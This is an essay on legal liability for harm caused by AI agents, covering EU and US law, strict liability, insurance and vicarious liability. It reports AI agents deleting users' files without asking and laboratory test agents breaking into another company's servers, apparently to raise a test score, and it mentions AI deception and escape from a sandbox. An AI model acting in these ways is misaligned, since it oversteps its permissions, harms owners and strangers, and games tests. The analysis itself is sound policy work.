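The most promising comparison is with the same agent plus a safeguard. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach in a 2009 case about airbags that had opened when a car hit potholes. It asked whether a safer design had been ready for production when the manufacturer sold the car, and whether the manufacturer could reasonably have been expected to use it. These questions are easy to answer when an agent deletes files, because software can ask for confirmation or keep deleted files for a few days, as Railway began to do after the PocketOS incident. The claimant doesn't have to explain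 why the model deleted the files.

Some kinds of misbehaviour have no known remedy that would leave the agent useful. In such cases, the German court would weigh the product's risks against its benefits and ask whether the manufacturer should have sold it at all. This test resembles the Hand formula, so for design defects, product liability is closer to negligence than the phrase "liability without fault" suggests. Liability under the Directive always requires a defect, unlike strict liability under the American CLAIM Act.

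One claimant's proof of a defect may help others. In 2015, the Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a series with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in the particular device. Copies of the same AI model version are more alike than any two pacemakers. The maker would reply that copies behave differently with different tools and instructions, so a failure in one customer's set-up is weak evidence of a defect in another's.

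### Who has to pay, and who has to prove what

The victim can sue both the software firm that made the agent and the AI laboratory whose model is a component of it, and can collect the full amount from either. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as the French news site ActuIA stresses in *Agents IA* (2026). If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative instead. A shop is liable only if it fails to name its supplier or a responsible company within a month.

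The laboratory has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. It would probably use this defence against a claim about deletions, arguing that the software firm should not have let the agent delete files without confirmation. A business that merely uses an agent can't be liable under the Directive unless it has substantially modified the agent, so the restaurant group in the cheese case would owe nothing under it.

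Contract terms can't reduce what the victim receives, so the liability caps that PocketOS faced would not limit a consumer's claim. The maker also owes no less when a stranger contributed to the damage, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent read and followed. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award.

Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive helps them in two ways. The first is disclosure. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, which for an agent might include logs, test results and reports of similar incidents. The defendant may even have to compile documents that don't yet exist. Courts must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. American claimants are used to disclosure like this,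 but Reed Smith expects a significant change in European countries where it has traditionally been limited, and warns companies that messages to their in-house lawyers are not privileged in many of those countries.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | How it might apply to an agent |
|---|---|---|
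| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The maker will not hand over the logs |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect | The agent kept no logs although the law required them |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Asked to remove duplicates, the agent deleted everything |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | The causal link | An agent that deletes without asking, and missing files |
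| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Nobody can explain why the model acted as it did |

The last presumption is the most important for AI. Suppose the evidence suggests a 65% chance that the files disappeared because of a defect in the agent and a 35% chance that the disk failed. A German court normally requires near certainty, so the claimant would lose. If the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult and that 65% makes the link likely, she wins unless the maker proves otherwise. According to the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even how its workings make the link harder to prove. But the Directive doesn't define "likely", and it is unclear how much variation it allows. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict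 with the ban on stricter national rules.

### An agent that deletes a private person's photos

A retired teacher in Munich buys an agent in 2027 from an Irish software firm and asks it to remove duplicate photos from her laptop. The agent deletes the whole collection, empties the recycle bin and erases the copies in her online storage. A recovery company charges €1,800 and restores most of the pictures.

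Only natural persons, meaning humans and not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

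The teacher is a natural person, and her photos are private data. Nicolas (2026) writes for German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that from 9 December consumers can claim for lost data. The exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for other property. If she also tutored for money, she could claim for damage to a laptop she used both privately and for tutoring, but not for the loss of files she used for both.

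Her €1,800 counts because the Directive covers the cost of restoring data. If she could have downloaded surviving online copies for free, she would have had no material loss to claim. National law determines whether she can also be compensated for the sentimental value of the unrecoverable pictures, and German law rarely allows this. Under the old rules, victims bore the first €500 of property damage themselves. Januschewsky notes that the new rules drop this threshold, which matters when the typical loss is small.

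She has a good case on the defect, because deleting everything is an obvious malfunction in an agent that was asked to remove duplicates. If she had asked it only to free up space, the firm could argue that the agent had done so, and she would need the comparison with an agent that has a confirmation step. Few people would go to court alone over €1,800, but EU law allows consumer associations to sue on behalf of many victims. If one faulty update had done the same to 20,000 customers, the claims would total €36 million.

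She would get nothing if the agent had instead lost €1,800 of her savings on bad investments, because the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear its AI agent's losses, and the Directive's ban on limiting liability by contract would not help those customers.

### An agent that breaks into a company

Suppose an agent enters the servers of a hosting company in Paris, much as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's. It copies private files, and the company spends €400,000 on investigators, staff time and rebuilding machines.

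The claim fails because the claimant is a company. A sole trader's claim would also fail because the servers were used exclusively for work. The cheesemaker's claim would fail under the same rule, even if the cheesemaker were one person. Copying files also does not count as destroying them. People whose personal data was among the files might have a claim under data protection law, which the Directive does not affect.

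A claim faces a further obstacle if the agent was an unreleased model under test. The Directive treats a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means a first use *in the Union* in the course of business. A laboratory that tests a model in California has probably done neither, even if the model ends up in Paris. The court would then not decide whether the model was defective, although an agent that hacks strangers is plainly less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

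The outcome changes if a released agent wipes private photos that the hosting company was storing for its customers. Each customer can then claim, as a natural person who has lost private data, even if they never used the agent. The company still can't claim, though it probably had the largest bill.

According to its recitals, the directive excludes professional data to avoid excessive litigation. The usual argument that businesses should rely on their contracts is weaker here than it was for PocketOS, because a company can't negotiate with a laboratory whose agent enters its systems uninvited.

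### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The defence seems well suited to makers of AI agents, who often say that their agents' behaviour surprised them.

The development risk defence is narrower than it looks because it depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not on what the particular manufacturer knew. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler argued that no available inspection could have found the crack. The court refused the defence because bottles were known to sometimes have such cracks, even if nobody could tell which bottle had one.

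AI agents are in a similar position. A maker can't predict which instruction will lead its agent to delete the wrong files, but it knows that agents sometimes do. Matthias thought this kind of statistical knowledge insufficient for responsibility, but it was enough in the bottle case. The defence would be more likely to succeed for an entirely new kind of behaviour, such as agents on separate tasks leaving one another messages, but only until someone published an account of it.

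The ability to update a product narrows the defence further. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. The effect of that "or" is arguable, but the matching recital mentions only the period of control. On that reading, a firm that can still update its agent in 2029 can't rely on the defect having been undiscoverable when the agent was released in 2027.

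Member states may also exclude the defence, either by keeping existing laws that do so or by excluding it for specific categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. An agent's maker could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable defect.

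### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the new product rules. The directive dealt with claims based on fault, and would have covered claims by companies, claims against users and any kind of damage that national law recognises. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency in Tort Law*, Kim (2023) explains that both proposals mainly aimed to make proof easier and left national law to define fault and causation.

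Its main device was a presumption that the defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. To rely on it, the claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For most AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

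This would have helped the hosting company in Paris establish that the laboratory's carelessness caused the break-in. The company would still have had to prove that the laboratory was careless, for example by showing that it had ignored an alert. But the laboratory would then have had to show that the agent would have broken in even if it had been careful. Interface considers causation especially hard for victims of AI agents to prove, because it is difficult to show that more care would have prevented unpredictable behaviour.

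The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical reason in October 2026, when he told the European Parliament that there was "big reluctance" among national governments and no agreement in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The two explanations are compatible, since a proposal is easier to drop when governments don't want it.

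The agent break-ins of 2026 reopened the argument. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers testing and development. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argues that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI safety. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient.

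Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, has the best answer to this. The act lets authorities fine companies, but fines don't compensate victims. A violation of the act can help a claimant prove a defect or a breach of duty, but the hosting company would still need a legal claim, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't give it one.

A stronger argument for the withdrawal is that the proposal would have changed little. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, so people harmed by a careful laboratory's AI would have gained nothing. Kim also warns that describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable leads lawmakers to underestimate how much people can control. On this view, national courts can apply ordinary ideas of fault to the humans involved. But Kim thinks the main difficulty is that causation runs through the conduct of many people, and the presumption would have eased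 that difficulty.

National law now has to deal with claims by companies, claims against businesses that use agents, and purely financial losses, and it differs between countries. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and French courts apply this to financial loss too. The German code lists protected interests such as health and property, and usually doesn't cover financial loss alone. If the laboratory was careless, the Paris company could probably recover most of its €400,000. A company in Munich would have to argue that the intrusion damaged its property or fell under one of the exceptions.

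## The CLAIM Act and the case for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. As Stanciuc describes it, the bill would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, meaning people outside the deal between a developer and its customers, such as the cheesemaker or Hugging Face.

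Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so the definitions may still change. Those definitions could affect which victims can recover. If "harm" means only injury and property damage, Hugging Face's spending on investigators might not count, as it might not in negligence. A rule limited to released agents would also exclude the research model behind most of the July intrusion.

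### Which proposals still require a defect

A year before the Hawley–Murphy bill, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four kinds of claim: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. The last is strict liability, but it still requires a "defective condition", according to the wording quoted by Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). As under the European directive, the victim would have to prove that something was wrong with the system, but not that anyone was careless.

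The bill would make that proof easier. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer that a product was defective, even if nobody had identified the defect, when defects ordinarily cause incidents of that kind and other causes were not solely to blame. An agent hacking a stranger to improve its test score might well be that kind of incident. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the new rules would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Hugging Face might therefore still be able to use them.

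The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two model bills for American states. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, requires a defect for liability. To decide whether there was one, courts would consider whether the developer had tested the model properly and whether a person could have stopped it in time, given its speed and whether its actions could be undone. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds, so a stop button would have done little to help. Developers would also have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

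The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, requires neither a defect nor carelessness, but it covers only catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. The cheesemaker could not use the act for spoiled cheese alone unless the same model ruined more than 25,000 pallets, worth $40,000 each, in a year.

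| Proposal | Must the victim show a defect? | Harm covered | Position of deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Apparently not | Harm that AI agents cause to third parties | The draft is aimed at developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, but a court may infer one | Harm from a defective AI system | Liable if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Yes | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | Liable together with the developer if they helped cause the harm |
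| ARCH Act | No | Catastrophes only | Exempt, though other laws still apply to them |

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the ARCH Act, argues for dropping the defect requirement mainly because victims can't prove what happened inside a laboratory. That is just as true of the cheesemaker, so it doesn't justify the threshold. The threshold probably exists for political reasons, since a rule that covers only a few very large companies and very rare disasters will meet less opposition.

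### Whether AI development is abnormally dangerous

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity. Without such a statute, a claimant has to persuade a court that existing strict liability rules cover these activities.

The rule comes from the House of Lords' 1868 decision in *Rylands v Fletcher*. A mill owner in Lancashire had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected something that was "likely to do mischief if it escapes". In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026), the business law professor Deven Desai argues that AI programs probably fit this rule. A laboratory that loses control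 of software it meant to keep in a sandbox is in a similar position to the mill owner. Desai adds that the industry's own warnings, including the many pages on risks from frontier models in Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, would help claimants.

Modern American law is more demanding. The American Law Institute's most recent summary of the rule has two conditions:

1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved uses reasonable care.
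2. The activity is not in common usage.

The claimant in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) failed on the first condition. A tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. The railway spent nearly $1 million on the clean-up and argued that the chemical's shipper should be strictly liable. The appeals court rejected this argument because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, which made negligence law adequate.

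Evidence that monitoring would have caught the agents a day earlier supports Hugging Face's negligence claim, but OpenAI could use it to rebut the claim that care could not have made the tests safe. If OpenAI instead argues that no reasonable precaution would have stopped agents that found an unknown flaw, it helps to prove the first condition. Hugging Face could plead both negligence and strict liability, so that OpenAI's defense against one would support the other. But the rule covers only physical harm, so it might exclude the cost of investigators even if the tests were abnormally dangerous.

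The second condition, which Desai calls a hitch, depends on how a court describes the activity. Millions of people use AI, but very few companies train the most capable models, and fewer still test them on hacking with the safeguards off. Desai thinks lawyers could make a strong case about AI that gets out of control and isn't available to most people. Buying salmon through an ordinary commercial agent looks much more like common usage.

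In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the development of frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Ryan Calo predicts that courts will refuse to impose strict liability, but this depends on their seeing AI as socially useful. An older version of the rule, which many state courts still follow, weighs an activity's danger against its value to the community, although usefulness is not one of the two conditions above. Calo's prediction seems right for most agents. It is less certain for hacking tests, although a laboratory would say those tests are useful too.

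### Careful tests, but too many of them

In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell gave the main theoretical argument for strict liability. Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful each time they do something risky, but little reason to do it less often, because they don't have to pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Under strict liability they pay for those accidents too, so they also have a reason to cut back on the activity.

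In the Hugging Face example, each round of the careful laboratory's tests still has an expected harm to outsiders of $250,000. Suppose each extra round teaches the laboratory less than the one before. The values below are invented and already subtract the cost of running the tests carefully.

| Round | Value to the laboratory | Expected harm to outsiders | Runs under negligence? | Runs under strict liability? |
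|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | $250,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $600,000 | $250,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $350,000 | $250,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | $200,000 | $250,000 | Yes | No |
| 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 | Yes | No |

Under negligence law, the laboratory runs all five rounds because it gains from each one and owes outsiders nothing. It gains $2.1 million, the expected harm to outsiders is $1.25 million, and the net benefit to everyone is $850,000. Under strict liability, it stops after the third round. Its gain before paying for harm falls to $1.85 million, but the expected harm falls to $750,000, so the net benefit rises to $1.1 million.

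A court could in principle reach the same result through negligence by ruling that running the fourth round was careless. Courts rarely do this because they would need to know what each round was worth to the laboratory. They can judge whether somebody should have answered an alert, but they are poorly equipped to decide how many tests a company should run or how many agents it should release. Strict liability leaves those decisions to the laboratory, which has the information to make them.

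Strict liability also encourages precautions that no court would think to require. A laboratory that expects to pay $250,000 for every round has a reason to look for a new containment method, even though a jury couldn't blame it for failing to use one that nobody has invented.

The argument has a weakness when an activity benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose the fourth round would also give the public $100,000 worth of safety by exposing a flaw before a model's release. The round is then worth $300,000 in all, more than the expected harm, but the laboratory still cancels it because its own share is only $200,000. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence rests partly on such benefits. These benefits make strict liability hardest to defend for safety tests, unless a government pays for some of the testing. The objection is weaker for agents that companies sell, because customers pay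 for much of the benefit they get.

### Disasters too large to pay for

Liability deters a company too little when the harm would exceed what it can pay. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million. But a developer with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. It would turn down a $200,000 precaution that removed the risk entirely. If the catastrophe killed most people, there might also be no court to hear the case.

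The ARCH Act covers the harms most likely to bankrupt a developer. It makes every frontier developer that contributed to a model liable for the full amount of damages, so victims can pursue more than one company, but it doesn't require any of those companies to carry insurance.

Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers earlier. Weil would let courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview, describes these as disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". In a simplified form, the amount is

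punitive damages = expected harm too large to compensate ÷ chance of a near miss that leads to an award.

Suppose the same release also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million accident that reveals the same failure. The formula gives $1 million ÷ 0.001, or $1 billion, which the developer can pay. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1 billion is an expected cost of $1 million, so the $200,000 precaution is now worth buying.

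Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the proposal would extend them to developers who were neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's own loss, and in the example they are 200 times as large. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) offers some precedent for counting harm that nearly happened. The court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, and an AI catastrophe would mostly injure such people. A legislature might do better to impose a civil penalty, which goes to the state. The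 ARCH Act includes such penalties, but they apply only after a catastrophe.

The formula also needs a number that nobody has. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in ten thousand, the damages differ by a factor of 100. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a cruder rule in 2023 that avoids this estimate:

extra damages = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed minimum and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as deception by the AI, theft of other people's property or careless monitoring by its owner. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, the developer owes an extra $96 million for a $5 million accident that involved four of the signs. Judges could apply this formula more consistently than Weil's. But the values of *M* and *F* are arbitrary, so there is no reason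 to expect the total to match the risk.

Critics have argued that tort law can't deal with very large harms. In a reply on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that *existing* tort law deters these harms too little, but he doesn't think reform is hopeless, partly because harm from AI should be easier to trace to particular systems and companies than some other large-scale harms. The Hugging Face intrusion gives this some support because OpenAI identified its own agents, although this took more than a week and OpenAI had the logs.

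### Insurance, and the British rule for self-driving cars

A law could also require developers to buy liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Victims could then collect from the insurer, which would have a reason to inspect its customers. If the insurer charged the laboratory in the example $250,000 for each round of tests, the laboratory would stop after three rounds, as it would if it paid the victims directly. This works only if the insurer can observe the risk, because a flat annual premium would give the laboratory no reason to stop.

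Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report, that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the customer was careful and the law requires nothing more, the insurer owes nothing either, so it has no reason to charge for the remaining risk.

Great Britain has already combined the two for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. It works in this order:

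1. The victim claims from the car's insurer and has to prove only that the self-driving car caused the accident. Nobody has to show a defect or a careless human.
2. The insurer pays for death, injury and damage to other people's property, up to a limit for property. It can pay less if the victim was partly at fault.
3. The insurer may then recover the money from anyone else who is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

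An insurer may still have to prove a defect in the third step, but it has engineers, lawyers and many similar claims to draw on. Even if the owner neglected a safety update, the insurer must pay an injured pedestrian first and recover the money from the owner afterwards.

If the same rule applied to purchasing agents, the cheesemaker would send a $40,000 claim to the restaurant group's insurer. The insurer would pay and then decide whether to try to recover the money from the software firm. The cheesemaker would not need to know which company had trained the model or why the agent had cancelled the pickup.

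This would be harder for agents than for cars for three reasons. First, agents can be harder to trace to an owner than cars, which have number plates. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it was fighting. British drivers hit by an unidentified car can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers fund, and people harmed by agents would need something similar. Second, the damage from a car accident is limited, but one faulty update could make thousands of agents fail on the same day. Third, the British rule covers physical damage, so it wouldn't pay for investigators or lost bookings. The rule has had little testing even for cars, since Britain does not expect to authorise self-driving cars fully until the second half of 2027.

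Insurers may also refuse to cover AI, and if none sold the coverage, compulsory insurance would in effect ban AI agents. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted much broader exclusions for some of its policies.

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large American reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total, so the judgment-proof problem remains for larger accidents, but a similar pool would suit an industry with a few very large developers. The exclusions are also a poor argument for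 the present rules, because if insurers find a risk too uncertain to accept for a premium, there is little reason to leave it with a cheesemaker who is paid nothing to bear it.

### Small developers, open models and careless deployers

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies to both points. The argument about norms seems to favour strict liability, because negligence law, unlike strict liability, needs norms to define reasonable care. The argument about smaller developers is stronger. A small developer whose agents rarely hurt anyone would owe little on average, but a single large claim could ruin it, and an insurer would charge more for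 a company with no record. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by covering only developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which at present means a few wealthy companies.

Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, are harder to deal with. A laboratory can monitor a model that runs only on its own servers and switch it off if necessary, but it can't do either once it has published the parameters. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The ARCH Act limits the burden to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

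Strict liability is partly meant to reduce releases. Shavell's argument suggests that a developer should publish fewer models if publishing them exposes strangers to a risk it can't control. But as in the fourth round of tests, developers of open models give most of the benefit away and so have no revenue from which to pay for the harm. A rule that doesn't account for this would discourage some releases that do more good than harm. It might also have little effect on a foreign developer with no American assets. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name someone in the United States who can accept legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but wouldn't help plaintiffs collect damages.

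Kahn also mentions that strict liability could lead AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. A company that has to pay for the harm its customers' agents cause may prefer to run the agents itself. That might make the agents safer, but it would leave fewer independent firms like the one that sold the purchasing agent.

In many cases the deployer could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The restaurant group's manager approvals, for example, cost $600 a year and avoid an expected loss of $800. If the developer always pays for the harm, the group saves $600 by switching the approvals off, and the developer's expected costs rise by $800.

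The simplest reply is that deployers can remain liable in negligence, as the ARCH Act allows. Developers could also build in approval steps that customers can't switch off, or charge careless customers more. But the ARCH Act would bar them from making a careless deployer reimburse them by contract. The ban is meant to stop large laboratories from using contracts to shift their costs onto small firms, but it is broad enough to also protect deployers that are at fault.

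Deployers often can't judge the risk, either. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which finds some merit on both sides, asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all of it. Anat Lior would put primary responsibility on the frontier laboratories in many cases, and give a share to companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contributed to the harm. The AI LEAD Act offers a practical compromise by letting a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The victim can then still sue the deployer when the developer is abroad or bankrupt, but a restaurant group doesn't have to defend every case about a model it didn't help build.

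ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two alternatives to liability. The first gives developers immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. Developers could then be open about failures without creating evidence against themselves, which would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages investigation. But immunity would leave an audited developer's victims with nothing unless the law also created the second alternative, a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. American vaccine makers have had a version of this combination since the 1980s. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and the law bars most lawsuits against the manufacturers. A tax on AI agents could work similarly, but a flat rate would charge careful and careless developers the same.

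### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration supports liability for AI harms but sees no need for new liability rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, but it didn't specify the consequences of not doing so. Kahn considers this the closest the administration had come to imposing an obligation on the laboratories. Disclosure helps victims under any liability rule, because some never notice an intrusion.

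The case for waiting to legislate is respectable. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can deal with much of the problem while Congress is deadlocked. Calo expects negligence law to lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Judges can also adjust a rule as they learn more about agents, whereas a statute written in 2026 may be a poor fit by 2030.

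But waiting leaves companies and victims unsure who pays. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share that responsibility. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to the law. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that would instead protect developers when a third party misuses their tools and have Congress avoid open-ended liability. That protection would not cover the cheese case or the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody misused the agents in either.

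Bessent's own principle is that creators should be liable for what they build and generate. Taken literally, it would make even careful creators liable, which negligence law does not, so it supports a statute much like Trahan's.

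## Treating the agent like an employee: vicarious liability

Strict liability for AI agents would probably need a statute, but vicarious liability already exists, and courts could extend it to them without waiting for Congress. If AI agents counted as employees, the restaurant group in the cheese case would owe the cheesemaker $40,000 even if nobody at the group had been careless. Lee notes in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that many people find agency law an intuitive framework for AI agents and that many others are sceptical.

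### The ordinary rule and why software doesn't fit it

A claimant has to establish three things, as Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains:

1. Somebody committed a tort.
2. That person was the defendant's employee, not an independent contractor with a business of their own.
3. The employee committed the tort in the course of employment.

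An employer can be vicariously liable without having been careless. Courts justify this partly on the grounds that the employer profits from the work, can train and discipline its staff, and is more likely than an employee to have money or insurance. The employee is liable too, though victims usually prefer to sue the employer.

Under American agency law, software can't meet the second condition. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" agrees to act for another and under the other's control. A restatement summarises case law, and judges often follow it although it doesn't bind them. A comment in this one describes software as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted by Powell in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*) and classes programs as "instrumentalities", or tools, of the people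 who use them. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement, compares such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

The comment describes the programs available "[a]t present", and Powell thinks the drafters had in mind software that only follows its programming. A court could therefore decide that today's agents are different. Until one does, the restaurant group is legally the user of a faulty tool. It is bound by many of the contracts the tool makes, but it generally has to pay for an accident only if it was careless.

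The first condition is harder to meet. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains that tort law links a particular wrongdoer to a particular victim. If an agent's learned behaviour does the damage and no human acted wrongfully, the law treats the loss much like storm damage. Unlike a storm, however, the agent was working for the restaurant group, which chose to give it a human buyer's job. Under the present rule, a company can reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

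### Three ways to find a wrong

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, object to exactly this. They argue that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". They propose two devices, both of which the law already uses for humans and companies:

- **Ascribed intention.** The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
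- **Objective standards.** The law would measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever anybody had in mind. An agent doing a job that demands more of a human, such as managing a client's money, would have to meet the higher standard.

Under the first device, a court could presume that the agents intended to enter the servers and attribute that intention to OpenAI. This would give Hugging Face the intention its trespass claim otherwise lacks, but it would still have to show that the intrusion had impaired its machines.

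Some legal rules have good reason to consider a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who had sent threatening messages had some awareness of their effect, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. That is true of the software, but a company that has to pay damages for what its chatbot writes about politicians may well make it refuse to discuss them.

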